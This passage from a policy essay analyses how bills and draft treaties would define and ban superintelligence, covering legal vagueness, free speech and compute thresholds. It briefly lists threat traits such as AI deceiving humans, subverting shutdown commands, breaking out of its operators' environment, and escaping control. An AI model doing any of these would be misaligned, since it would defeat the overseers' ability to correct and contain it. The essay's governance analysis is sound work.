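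A legislature can also simply choose a definition. People disagree about when a child becomes an adult, but the law in many countries says eighteen, and the disagreement doesn't make the law meaningless. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison" that can't define anything, because people differ enormously and there is no standard set of tasks to compare them on. Such a comparison can't be used in a theorem, but courts regularly make them, as when they decide a negligence case by asking what a reasonable person would have done.

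Borderline cases would remain even if everybody accepted one definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI from systems built for one function. It classifies models that predict the structure of many classes of molecules as general-purpose because users can adapt them to various tasks, but someone could just as reasonably call predicting molecular structure a single task.

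The hardest borderline case for AGI is a system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Raising or lowering the threshold doesn't resolve such a case, because the law would also have to say whether, for example, great skill at mathematics can make up for a bad memory. A legislature worried about loss of control might reasonably ignore most of a system's weaknesses and consider only the strengths that would let it act against people's wishes.

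Detecting hidden abilities is a separate problem from defining terms. Even if everyone agrees on what counts as a poison, a toxicologist still has to test for it. In May 2026, ARC Prize explained the failures of two leading models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, a newer model had almost completed the test. A regulator who judged the next generation of models by the last would have been badly wrong within four months.

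A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. Astra achieved its 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, according to R&D World. An inspector without this adapter might have recorded a lower score. A model could therefore be under a legal limit when it is released and exceed it a month later, only because somebody wrote better software around it.

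### When a vague law is good enough

Defenders of a ban can reply that laws work well without precise boundaries. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, and it keeps them out even if people argue about bicycles and roller skates. Such a law needs to clearly cover most of what its makers are worried about, and AGI has clear cases too. A chess program isn't AGI, while a system that could learn any job done at a computer, and do it better than the people who do it now, would be AGI on almost anyone's definition.

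A law must identify what it bans, but this only requires that there be clear cases, since hardly any law sorts every possible case. There are clear cases of AGI, so the objection that it can't be defined isn't a dealbreaker in its general form.

But this reply works less well for an AGI ban than for a park rule. Most things people might drive into a park are obviously vehicles or obviously not. A ban on AGI would mainly apply to the next models from a handful of companies, and people disagree about whether those models would count as AGI. The companies would need to know whether a model was banned before spending billions on training it, and courts are less tolerant of vague laws when the penalty is prison.

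A ban would also change companies' incentives in defining AGI. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it good commercial reasons to define AGI broadly. If developing AGI were a crime, the company's lawyers would argue for a narrow definition and quote Walsh, while prosecutors would quote Brockman to support a broad one.

Waiting for a clear case is also much riskier with AGI. A park keeper can turn a car away at the gate, but if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, the first system that everyone recognises as AGI may already be out of control. That is one more reason for a ban to stop work some distance short of AGI, at a level where reasonable people will say the system isn't AGI at all. The exact level will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. A ban that forbids "AGI" without choosing a level is badly designed, but better drafting can fix that.

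However well a law is drafted, a government needs good tests to find out what a model will be able to do, and a margin for abilities that are discovered later. Before training there is no model to test, so a rule that applies at that stage has to rely on something like the amount of computation the developer plans to use.

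## How bills define the banned system, and whether the definitions work

A law can identify the system it bans by the harm the system could cause, by how its abilities compare with people's, or by some earlier trait that suggests such a system is close. The American bill uses all three.

### Banning an outcome

The simplest wording would ban any AI that could cause human extinction. Campaigners often talk this way, and it accurately describes what they fear. But it would be hard to enforce as a criminal offence. No court would exist after an extinction, so prosecutors would have to bring the case beforehand. They would need to prove that a system that had not harmed anyone could cause human extinction, and the developer would call experts to testify that it couldn't.

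Many ordinary laws do depend on outcomes, but they work because a society can survive the first few failures and fix the law afterwards. If companies find a way to avoid a tax, the government loses some revenue and then closes the loophole. Judges worked out the limits of manslaughter over centuries of cases, each heard after someone had died. A law against extinction would have to work the first time, because nobody would be left to fix it after a failure.

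Nuclear agreements get round the difficulty by controlling things that come before the explosion, such as plutonium and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a country would need for a bomb, and its inspectors account for plutonium on that basis. A separate arrangement among exporting countries restricts missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Neither threshold marks the exact point at which disaster becomes possible. A skilled designer could probably build a bomb with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the threshold is still practical because inspectors can weigh the material.

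So a ban defined purely by outcome is badly designed, but that is not an argument against other kinds of ban. Hardly any detailed drafts rely on outcomes alone. MIRI's draft, for instance, caps training runs and controls chips. Campaigners can also use a broad slogan while legislators write a more exact definition. The 1994 US ban on "assault weapons" listed some guns by name and identified others by their features.

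### The American definition of superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar published a summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one qualifies.

The first half of the definition compares the system with people. Sanders and Casar's summary covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. GPT-6 Astra came out the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it was AGI, as OpenAI's president suggested, the summary's definition arguably covered a product that customers could already use. The introduced bill sets a higher standard. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause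 AI and jail violators* (2026), the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equals people would not qualify.

Astra probably falls below the higher standard if the comparison is with professionals, since Epoch AI's researchers would have sent back all the office work it did for them. It would very likely beat a randomly chosen adult in most subjects that universities teach, but it would usually lose to the best specialist in each subject. The press accounts of the bill don't mention which people the system should be compared with.

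There is also no agreed list of domains, so it is unclear what counts as "most" of them. A prosecutor could divide mathematics into forty branches and count each as a domain in which the model outperforms people, while the company's lawyer could divide management, teaching and nursing in the same way to show that it doesn't. Congress could fix both problems by naming the abilities it cares about and choosing a comparison group, such as the median professional in each field. It would have to leave out abilities, such as hearing, that make little difference to the danger.

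Congress could also add conditions to the definition. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that performs better than people across domains, can operate on its own for long periods and might modify itself to escape human control, according to the legislation-summary site Congress Docket. A system that needs constant supervision would fall outside that definition, however capable it was. The definition is closer to what people fear, but its extra conditions give a defendant more to dispute.

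The September summary covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level as well as those that had already reached it. Without a phrase like this, a company could stop just short of the limit and sell the last step separately. The phrase also helps cover models that reach the level only with additional software, since adding software is usually an easy modification. But it is difficult to decide what counts as easy, because a change that takes a large laboratory an afternoon might be impossible for everyone else.

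American gun law has used a similar phrase for decades. Its definition of a machine gun includes any weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and in 1973 a federal appeals court applied this to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. An AI law could be more precise by limiting the money or computing power needed for the change. But AI developers, unlike gunsmiths, often can't tell what a modification will do until they try it.

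The second half of the definition covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This improves on a rule based only on outcomes because the ban can apply before the system harms anyone. But nobody can safely test whether a system could actually destroy or disempower humanity. Evaluators can check whether a model hacks, manipulates people or resists shutdown, and a jury would then have to decide whether these abilities would be enough to overthrow humanity.

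The September summary added that disempowerment could include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is far easier than disempowering humanity, and someone might do it with a good propaganda generator. News accounts of the introduced bill omit this phrase when describing the second half of the definition.

Both halves of the definition also apply only after a model has been trained, so a company can train one in good faith, test it, and discover that it has committed a crime. The sponsors seem to have expected this, because their summary has the new federal agency supervising the "destruction of artificial superintelligence", which is a sensible precaution only if people can still destroy the system.

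### Precursors

To act sooner, the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that displays at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." According to Reason, the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six.

Roll Call's paraphrase and Reason's quotations together cover five of the six traits. The table applies those five to existing systems, relying on Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) for the last three.

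| Trait | Do existing systems have it? | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, according to the sponsors | Whether automating part of the work is enough, and how much acceleration is "great" |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, according to the sponsors | Whether a model counts if it needs an expert's guidance |
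| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on the comparison | Whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or no help at all |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, if any deception counts | Whether the deception has to be harmful or unrequested |
| Modifying its own functions | Yes, if ordinary software updates count | Whether the system has to change its own abilities without approval |

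Read literally, the fourth trait would cover some narrow AI. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professional players partly by bluffing, and a program that bluffs well can deceive humans. Hardly anyone thinks Pluribus could lead to superintelligence, so a sensible court would try to exclude it, but might not be able to if the list takes priority over the general phrase "could lead to".

A list can be too narrow as well as too broad. After the 1994 US assault weapons ban, manufacturers removed listed features such as bayonet mounts and sold nearly the same rifles. Those features were easy to identify but had little effect on how deadly the rifles were. The ability to speed up AI research is a much better precursor to list, because a system that does this well could help build its own successor. It's also harder to remove from a model without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

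### AI that speeds up AI research

The first trait covers any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Reason argues that leading companies already sell such systems. It quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers. If so, developing or possessing one of these models would be illegal as soon as the bill took effect.

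METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

AI may not be responsible for all of the doubling in the rate of progress. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase, the rate without it would have been about 1.5 times the old one, so AI made progress about a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). If AI accounts for the whole increase, it made progress twice as fast. This arithmetic assumes that the effects of different causes add together. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which models are best at, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. A doubling sounds like great acceleration, but a jury could reasonably call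 an increase of a third either great or modest.

Reason says people could argue about "greatly" but not about "automate." But "automate" is also open to dispute. A program that schedules experiments automates part of AI research, and laboratories had such programs long before anyone worried about superintelligence. "The process" could instead mean the whole job, from choosing a question to interpreting the results. Judges sometimes resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so they could favour this narrower reading. Epoch's trials suggest that current models don't meet it, because the models still needed a person to correct them. A company's lawyers would still be unwise to rely on this argument when the sponsors have announced that the models do qualify.

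Casar has since made this trait the focus of his campaign. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once without defining it. A skinny bill would have to define the term, and it would be hard to distinguish a laboratory whose models run its research from one whose researchers use models to write code.

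### Whether the breadth is deliberate

Some of the breadth is clearly intended. Sanders told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced", and both sponsors describe the bill as a way to slow the industry down. People who think the next model could be dangerous won't consider it a flaw that the ban affects the current one. A limit set below the point of danger will always cover some systems that aren't dangerous, but waiting until a model fully automates AI research could mean acting too late.

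Other parts of the bill suggest that its sponsors didn't mean to outlaw every leading model permanently. The bill would pause development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Companies would submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would have little to approve if the precursor ban had already made every serious model illegal. Casar also told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

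The two parts could fit together if companies removed the forbidden traits first. The September summary had the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removal might work for some kinds of hacking. It seems unlikely to work for deception, because any system that writes fluent prose can write a convincing lie, or for accelerating AI research, which is mostly programming and mathematics.

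The list of forbidden acts is also broad, and two of the bans are useful. Reason notes that the ban on deployment includes internal deployment. Otherwise, a company could keep a powerful model off the market and use it to build the next one, which is what the first trait is about. The ban on funding would apply to investors, who are easier to find than a secret laboratory and have more to lose.

Anyone who has downloaded a capable model with published weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, possesses that model. A student with a copy on a university computer could therefore be breaking the law if the model has one listed trait. Preventing people from running dangerous models is a reasonable aim, but it makes little sense to start with a model that millions of people already have. The bill could exempt models released before a certain date, or limit the offence to people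 who refuse to surrender a model after the department has listed it. Either change would leave today's published models in circulation, along with whatever people can build from them.

The penalties make these details important. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison in some cases, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk explains that companies would face forced dissolution and the loss of their charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

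According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. This standard seems harsh for a student but reasonable for a developer. No company can be sure what its next large model will be able to do, so if the law required intent, every company could train the model and claim it hadn't expected the model's abilities. Under a recklessness standard, it would at least have to show that it had taken the risk seriously. But critics are right that the standard is only fair if the developer can tell what it was supposed to avoid.

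### The British bill

Alex Sobel's bill in the House of Commons covers operating a superintelligent system as well as developing or deploying one. It would therefore apply to someone who runs a system built abroad, and most of the AI used in Britain comes from abroad.

Because the bill bans a kind of system, it depends on a definition of superintelligence and raises the same questions about which people and tasks to use for comparison. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, also proposed precursor bans in its 2024 policy plan, which would have prohibited AI that improves other AI at machine speed and AI that can break out of the environment its operators put it in. Breaking out is easier to test than intelligence, because evaluators can build a closed environment and see whether the model escapes.

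The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. Private members' bills compete for a few hours of debate on such Fridays. When time runs out, a single MP's objection can usually block a bill that hasn't been debated, so a bill without government support can fail without anyone discussing its definitions.

### Vague criminal laws

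An American court can refuse to enforce a criminal law because it is too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to be clear enough that ordinary people can understand what it forbids and that police and prosecutors aren't free to decide that for themselves. This applies even when the law addresses a serious danger.

The closest precedent for striking down the bill's definition is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for violent felonies, and one clause defined these to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate how risky it was and decide how much risk was enough. After they had disagreed for years, the Supreme Court struck the clause down as unconstitutionally vague.

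"Could lead to" superintelligence looks even worse, since courts have plenty of experience with burglary but none with superintelligence. But in *Johnson* the Supreme Court did not object in general to laws that apply a standard of risk to a defendant's actual conduct, and a prosecutor under the American bill could put an actual model in evidence. If the six listed traits are the only ones that count, the jury could also ignore the general phrase and ask whether the model has one of them. The trait of hacking into computers would probably survive a challenge, though "greatly accelerate" is more doubtful.

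Courts have tolerated some loose definitions in drug law. Chemists used to evade drug bans by changing a molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress also banned substances with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to an illegal drug's. Chemists disagree about what makes two molecules similar. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which substance it was, and it noted that such a requirement reduces any problem of vagueness. A ban on AI would be safer from a vagueness challenge if it required similar knowledge. This is an argument for reserving the longest sentences for deliberate violations.

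The vagueness rule is also less strict when a law regulates businesses and the penalties are civil, because companies can hire lawyers and ask a regulator what a rule means. Even if a court refused to send anyone to prison for building a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, a better-drafted law might still let the government refuse a charter or order a company to stop. The pause is unlikely to be struck down as vague, because the pause uses a number.

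### Code and scientific papers as speech

Free speech is a more serious obstacle to the part of a ban that would stop people publishing what they know. In 1979 the government sued to prevent *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had put it together from interviews and public sources. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone.

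A federal judge temporarily blocked the article and rejected the magazine's claim that the Act was too vague. After a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. Because the case was dropped, no higher court reviewed the judge's ruling.

The case is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a ban, because a judge was willing to stop a publication that might spread the means of mass destruction. But the judge was ruling on a specific article about a weapon that everyone knew would work. A paper on training language models more efficiently is much less directly linked to any catastrophe, and thousands of people use such papers for harmless purposes. The case also suggests that a court order may not keep an idea secret for long once several people know it.

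The second well-known case concerned an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish in the 1990s. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. A district court held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide, so this case produced no final answer either.

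Later courts have generally accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not any idea it expressed.

By the same reasoning, a limit on training runs is fairly safe from a free-speech challenge. Running a calculation on 50,000 chips is an action, and the government can restrict it for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. Limits on chips are safer still. A ban on publishing a model's weights is less certain to survive. The weights are a file that someone can share like a document, but hardly anyone reads them, and their main use is to make a machine work. Companies might also challenge a ban on deploying a model by arguing that its answers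 are speech.

A ban on publishing research, such as the work on more capable models that MIRI's draft would restrict, would be the hardest to defend. Congress could forbid many of the experiments without much constitutional trouble, but forbidding people to write down an idea or explain it at a conference would restrict speech. Signing a treaty wouldn't help, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights.

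The government could still keep some methods secret by classifying research it pays for and by making confidentiality a condition of access to secret material. But independent theorists would remain free to publish, and their ideas would gradually help anyone trying to evade the ban. This problem is serious, and it would be more serious if future systems needed very little hardware. It isn't a dealbreaker as long as testing and using the ideas still takes equipment that the government can control.

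British courts have less power over such a law because they can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They could declare the law incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression and requires criminal offences to be clear, but it would stay in force unless Parliament or ministers changed it.

### Leaving the definition to an agency

Congress could describe the danger in general terms and let an agency decide which systems fit the description. Drug law already works this way. Congress set the criteria for a controlled drug, and the Attorney General can add substances to the list, which makes selling them a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a power to add drugs temporarily in an emergency. So Congress can let officials define part of a criminal offence if it gives them a clear enough principle to follow.

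Since 2024, courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the wording is ambiguous. They have also become skeptical when agencies claim sweeping powers that Congress didn't clearly grant. A ban should therefore explicitly authorize the department to define superintelligence and its precursors, and specify what the department must consider when it does.

Delegation helps most with vagueness. An agency could replace "greatly accelerate" with a named test and a score, then change the test as models improve. Better still, it could rule on a model before a company trains it. The American bill goes partway toward such a system, since it would require companies to submit plans before development. A jury wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is if approval protected a company from prosecution, because the main offence would then be training a model without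 permission.

It does much less for free speech. The judges in Bernstein's case worried about an official licensing publications, and a more expert official would raise the same concern. The department would need firm deadlines, narrow criteria and quick court review, and it might still lose in court.

The definition would also depend on who ran the department. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A secretary appointed by a president with that view could set the threshold so high that no system would meet it. Congress can limit this risk by setting a minimum standard in the statute and letting the agency tighten it but not loosen it. S. 2938, which covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, has another safeguard. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different definition, but it takes effect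 only if Congress approves it.

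## Limits on computing power as a substitute for a definition

A ban can avoid defining general intelligence by forbidding training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. A developer can tell before starting whether a planned run would exceed the limit. The limit is a proxy for danger because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But this relationship changes as methods improve, and developers can also make a model more capable in ways that may not count toward the limit.

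### Counting operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND.

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

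6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors can check a developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would finish this run in about 18 days.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give a figure 18 times too high. A law can specify details like which parameters to count much more easily than it can define intelligence.

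### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets different rules for runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Rule | A model at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | 7 billion parameters, 240 billion tokens |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, disclosure of code and data, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only | 70 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
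| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions | |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden | |

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. The agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

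Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but say nobody can confidently predict that before training. They set the main limit slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expected models under that limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted a margin in case methods improved. Reaching the 10^22 FLOP limit takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. They also limit post-training because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them have published weights. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but might stop them from making large changes.

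That margin has been shrinking, and no government has yet adopted the draft. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves as much as a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025. If they have become ten times as efficient each year, the equivalent is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are above the computation used for DeepSeek-V3.

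### Thresholds in existing law

Governments already use thresholds like these, but to impose duties on developers rather than to ban AI systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), about 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and can designate other models as posing systemic risk.

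California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers of these models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in 2025, a year after he vetoed an earlier one with the same threshold. When he vetoed that bill, he questioned whether the state should regulate by the size of a training run when it could evaluate actual risks.

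These laws show that a legislature can write a compute threshold and that companies can operate under it, but not that a threshold is accurate enough for a ban. If the European threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, the Commission can add a model that falls below it. Under a ban, the same errors would outlaw useful work or permit the system the ban was meant to prevent.

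### How quickly efficiency erodes a limit

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a run of L FLOP in t years' time will do what L × r^t does today. With a tripling every year, a run at MIRI's limit in five years would do what

10^24 × 3^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

does now, which is more than twice California's threshold.

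The tripling comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. It is close to the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites. Ho's own estimates have since risen. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then compared Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, to see how much ability extra computation buys by itself. The answer was 0.168 points on their scale for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. The leading models gained another 0.297 points a year that computation couldn't explain, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

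e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The 0.168 is an average over three families of four models each. Used separately, the families give annual gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress was tenfold a year. The estimate includes post-training and draws on several studies, but he says he might give a different number on another day.

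MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. It measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that already exists. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with the least training computation so far. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. Overall, the author expects about a 20-fold fall in the following year. Lines like these can rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI points out that this pace would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

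*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets a lower figure by pooling four estimates. The main one is based on the computation needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, so it isn't strictly a measure of training.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^26 does today |
|---|---|---|---|
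| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 5.0 |
| The 2024 paper led by Ho | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |

A hundredfold improvement might therefore happen within two years under a fixed limit, or it might take five. Either is too fast for a ban meant to last decades.

A ban might slow the erosion, though, because some of the measured gain probably comes from methods that help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older design for language models with the transformer, the design used in nearly all current ones. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress may have come from scaling up a few good ideas,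 and a cap would stop the scaling. Researchers would also find it harder to discover such ideas, because methods that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones.

This is only partly reassuring. The comparison included no training run above 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, its results still imply that efficiency more than doubles every year. Better training data also accounts for a good deal of recent progress, and a cap on the size of runs does less to stop people from improving their data.

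Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over the research. Tadepalli simulated this with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli says that 49% isn't the probability of this happening, because the data are too poor to estimate one. The biggest unknown was the rate of efficiency progress. But the result matters for a ban that leaves existing models running, as MIRI's does, because people could use those models to look for better methods.

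### Computation that a simple limit misses

A developer can also improve a model after the main training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it did more post-training on a smaller model. A limit on pre-training alone would have wrongly treated GPT-4.5 as the more capable model. The solution is to count all the training a model has ever had. Otherwise, a developer could split one forbidden run into several legal ones. The AI Act already refers to cumulative computation, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning.

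Cumulative counting won't catch everything. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that post-training a model to reason at length can take little computation and still improve its performance a lot. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for modifying old models may therefore be too high.

Users can then get more out of such a model by letting it work for longer. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the example needs 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to produce a million tokens of reasoning. Training it took 45 million times as much. Someone could spend a thousand times the usual computation on one hard problem without coming close to a limit designed for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing threshold imposes any duty based on the computation used to run a model. It regards training thresholds as a useful first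 screen but not as a way to govern models once they exist.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says that many methods of using extra running time reach a plateau, so a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the computation. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft, adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if dangerous performance needs a great deal of running time, it may be possible only on large groups of chips that inspectors already watch. Long reasoning is therefore a bigger problem for a ban when it makes one copy of a small model dangerous than when the danger comes from running thousands of copies at once.

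Developers can also copy a large model's abilities into a small one by training the small model on the large one's outputs, a process called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. Counts of training computation usually cover only the small model. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the count when a developer reuses an existing model. This would require developers to keep honest records of where their training data came from.

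Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. If a ban stopped anyone from training a better large model, small models would catch up with the best existing ones and then, with no better model to copy, have to improve by other means. The date of the ban therefore matters a great deal, because the strongest models available when it begins would set the level that much smaller ones could soon reach.

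Finally, a developer could divide a run among many sites. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without monitoring. A group that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but twenty groups coordinating perfectly could reach 10^25 in one year, using about $10 million of chips at 2025 prices. In practice they would lose time exchanging data over slow connections, though AI companies and smaller teams keep publishing better ways to train across distant sites. The draft treats chips that are networked to work together as one group, even if they are in different places, and limits the total memory of an unmonitored group. Barnett suggests stricter memory limits, smaller permitted groups and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent evader might disguise that traffic.

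### A high limit or a low one

This makes it hard for legislators to choose a limit. A low limit interferes with ordinary science and business, but better methods soon make it possible to build a dangerous system without exceeding a high one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A limit of 10^26 would interfere with very few people, but if efficiency triples every year, it becomes too high in just over two years. A limit of 10^24 lasts about six years at that rate and three if efficiency improves tenfold a year. In general, a limit L lasts

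t = log(D/L) / log r

years, where D is the computation that a dangerous system needs today. Lowering the limit tenfold buys the same amount of time whatever D is, about two years if r is 3. Nobody knows D, so nobody can say how much time any limit would buy in total.

Even a limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough to restrict a model that designs proteins. ESM3, released in 2024, took slightly more than that to train and would have needed one of MIRI's exceptions. The monitored band covers much smaller projects. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, but training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A university that wanted to repeat that training would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on its premises.

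Better methods also let the university do the same work with less computation, so it could keep its current abilities under a lower limit. But it would still own the same chips, and once those chips could train something dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor them regardless of what the university was using them for.

This is a design flaw in any ban that relies on one fixed limit for decades. It is less serious for a ban meant to last a few years, or one that keeps adjusting the limit.

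### Repairing the limit

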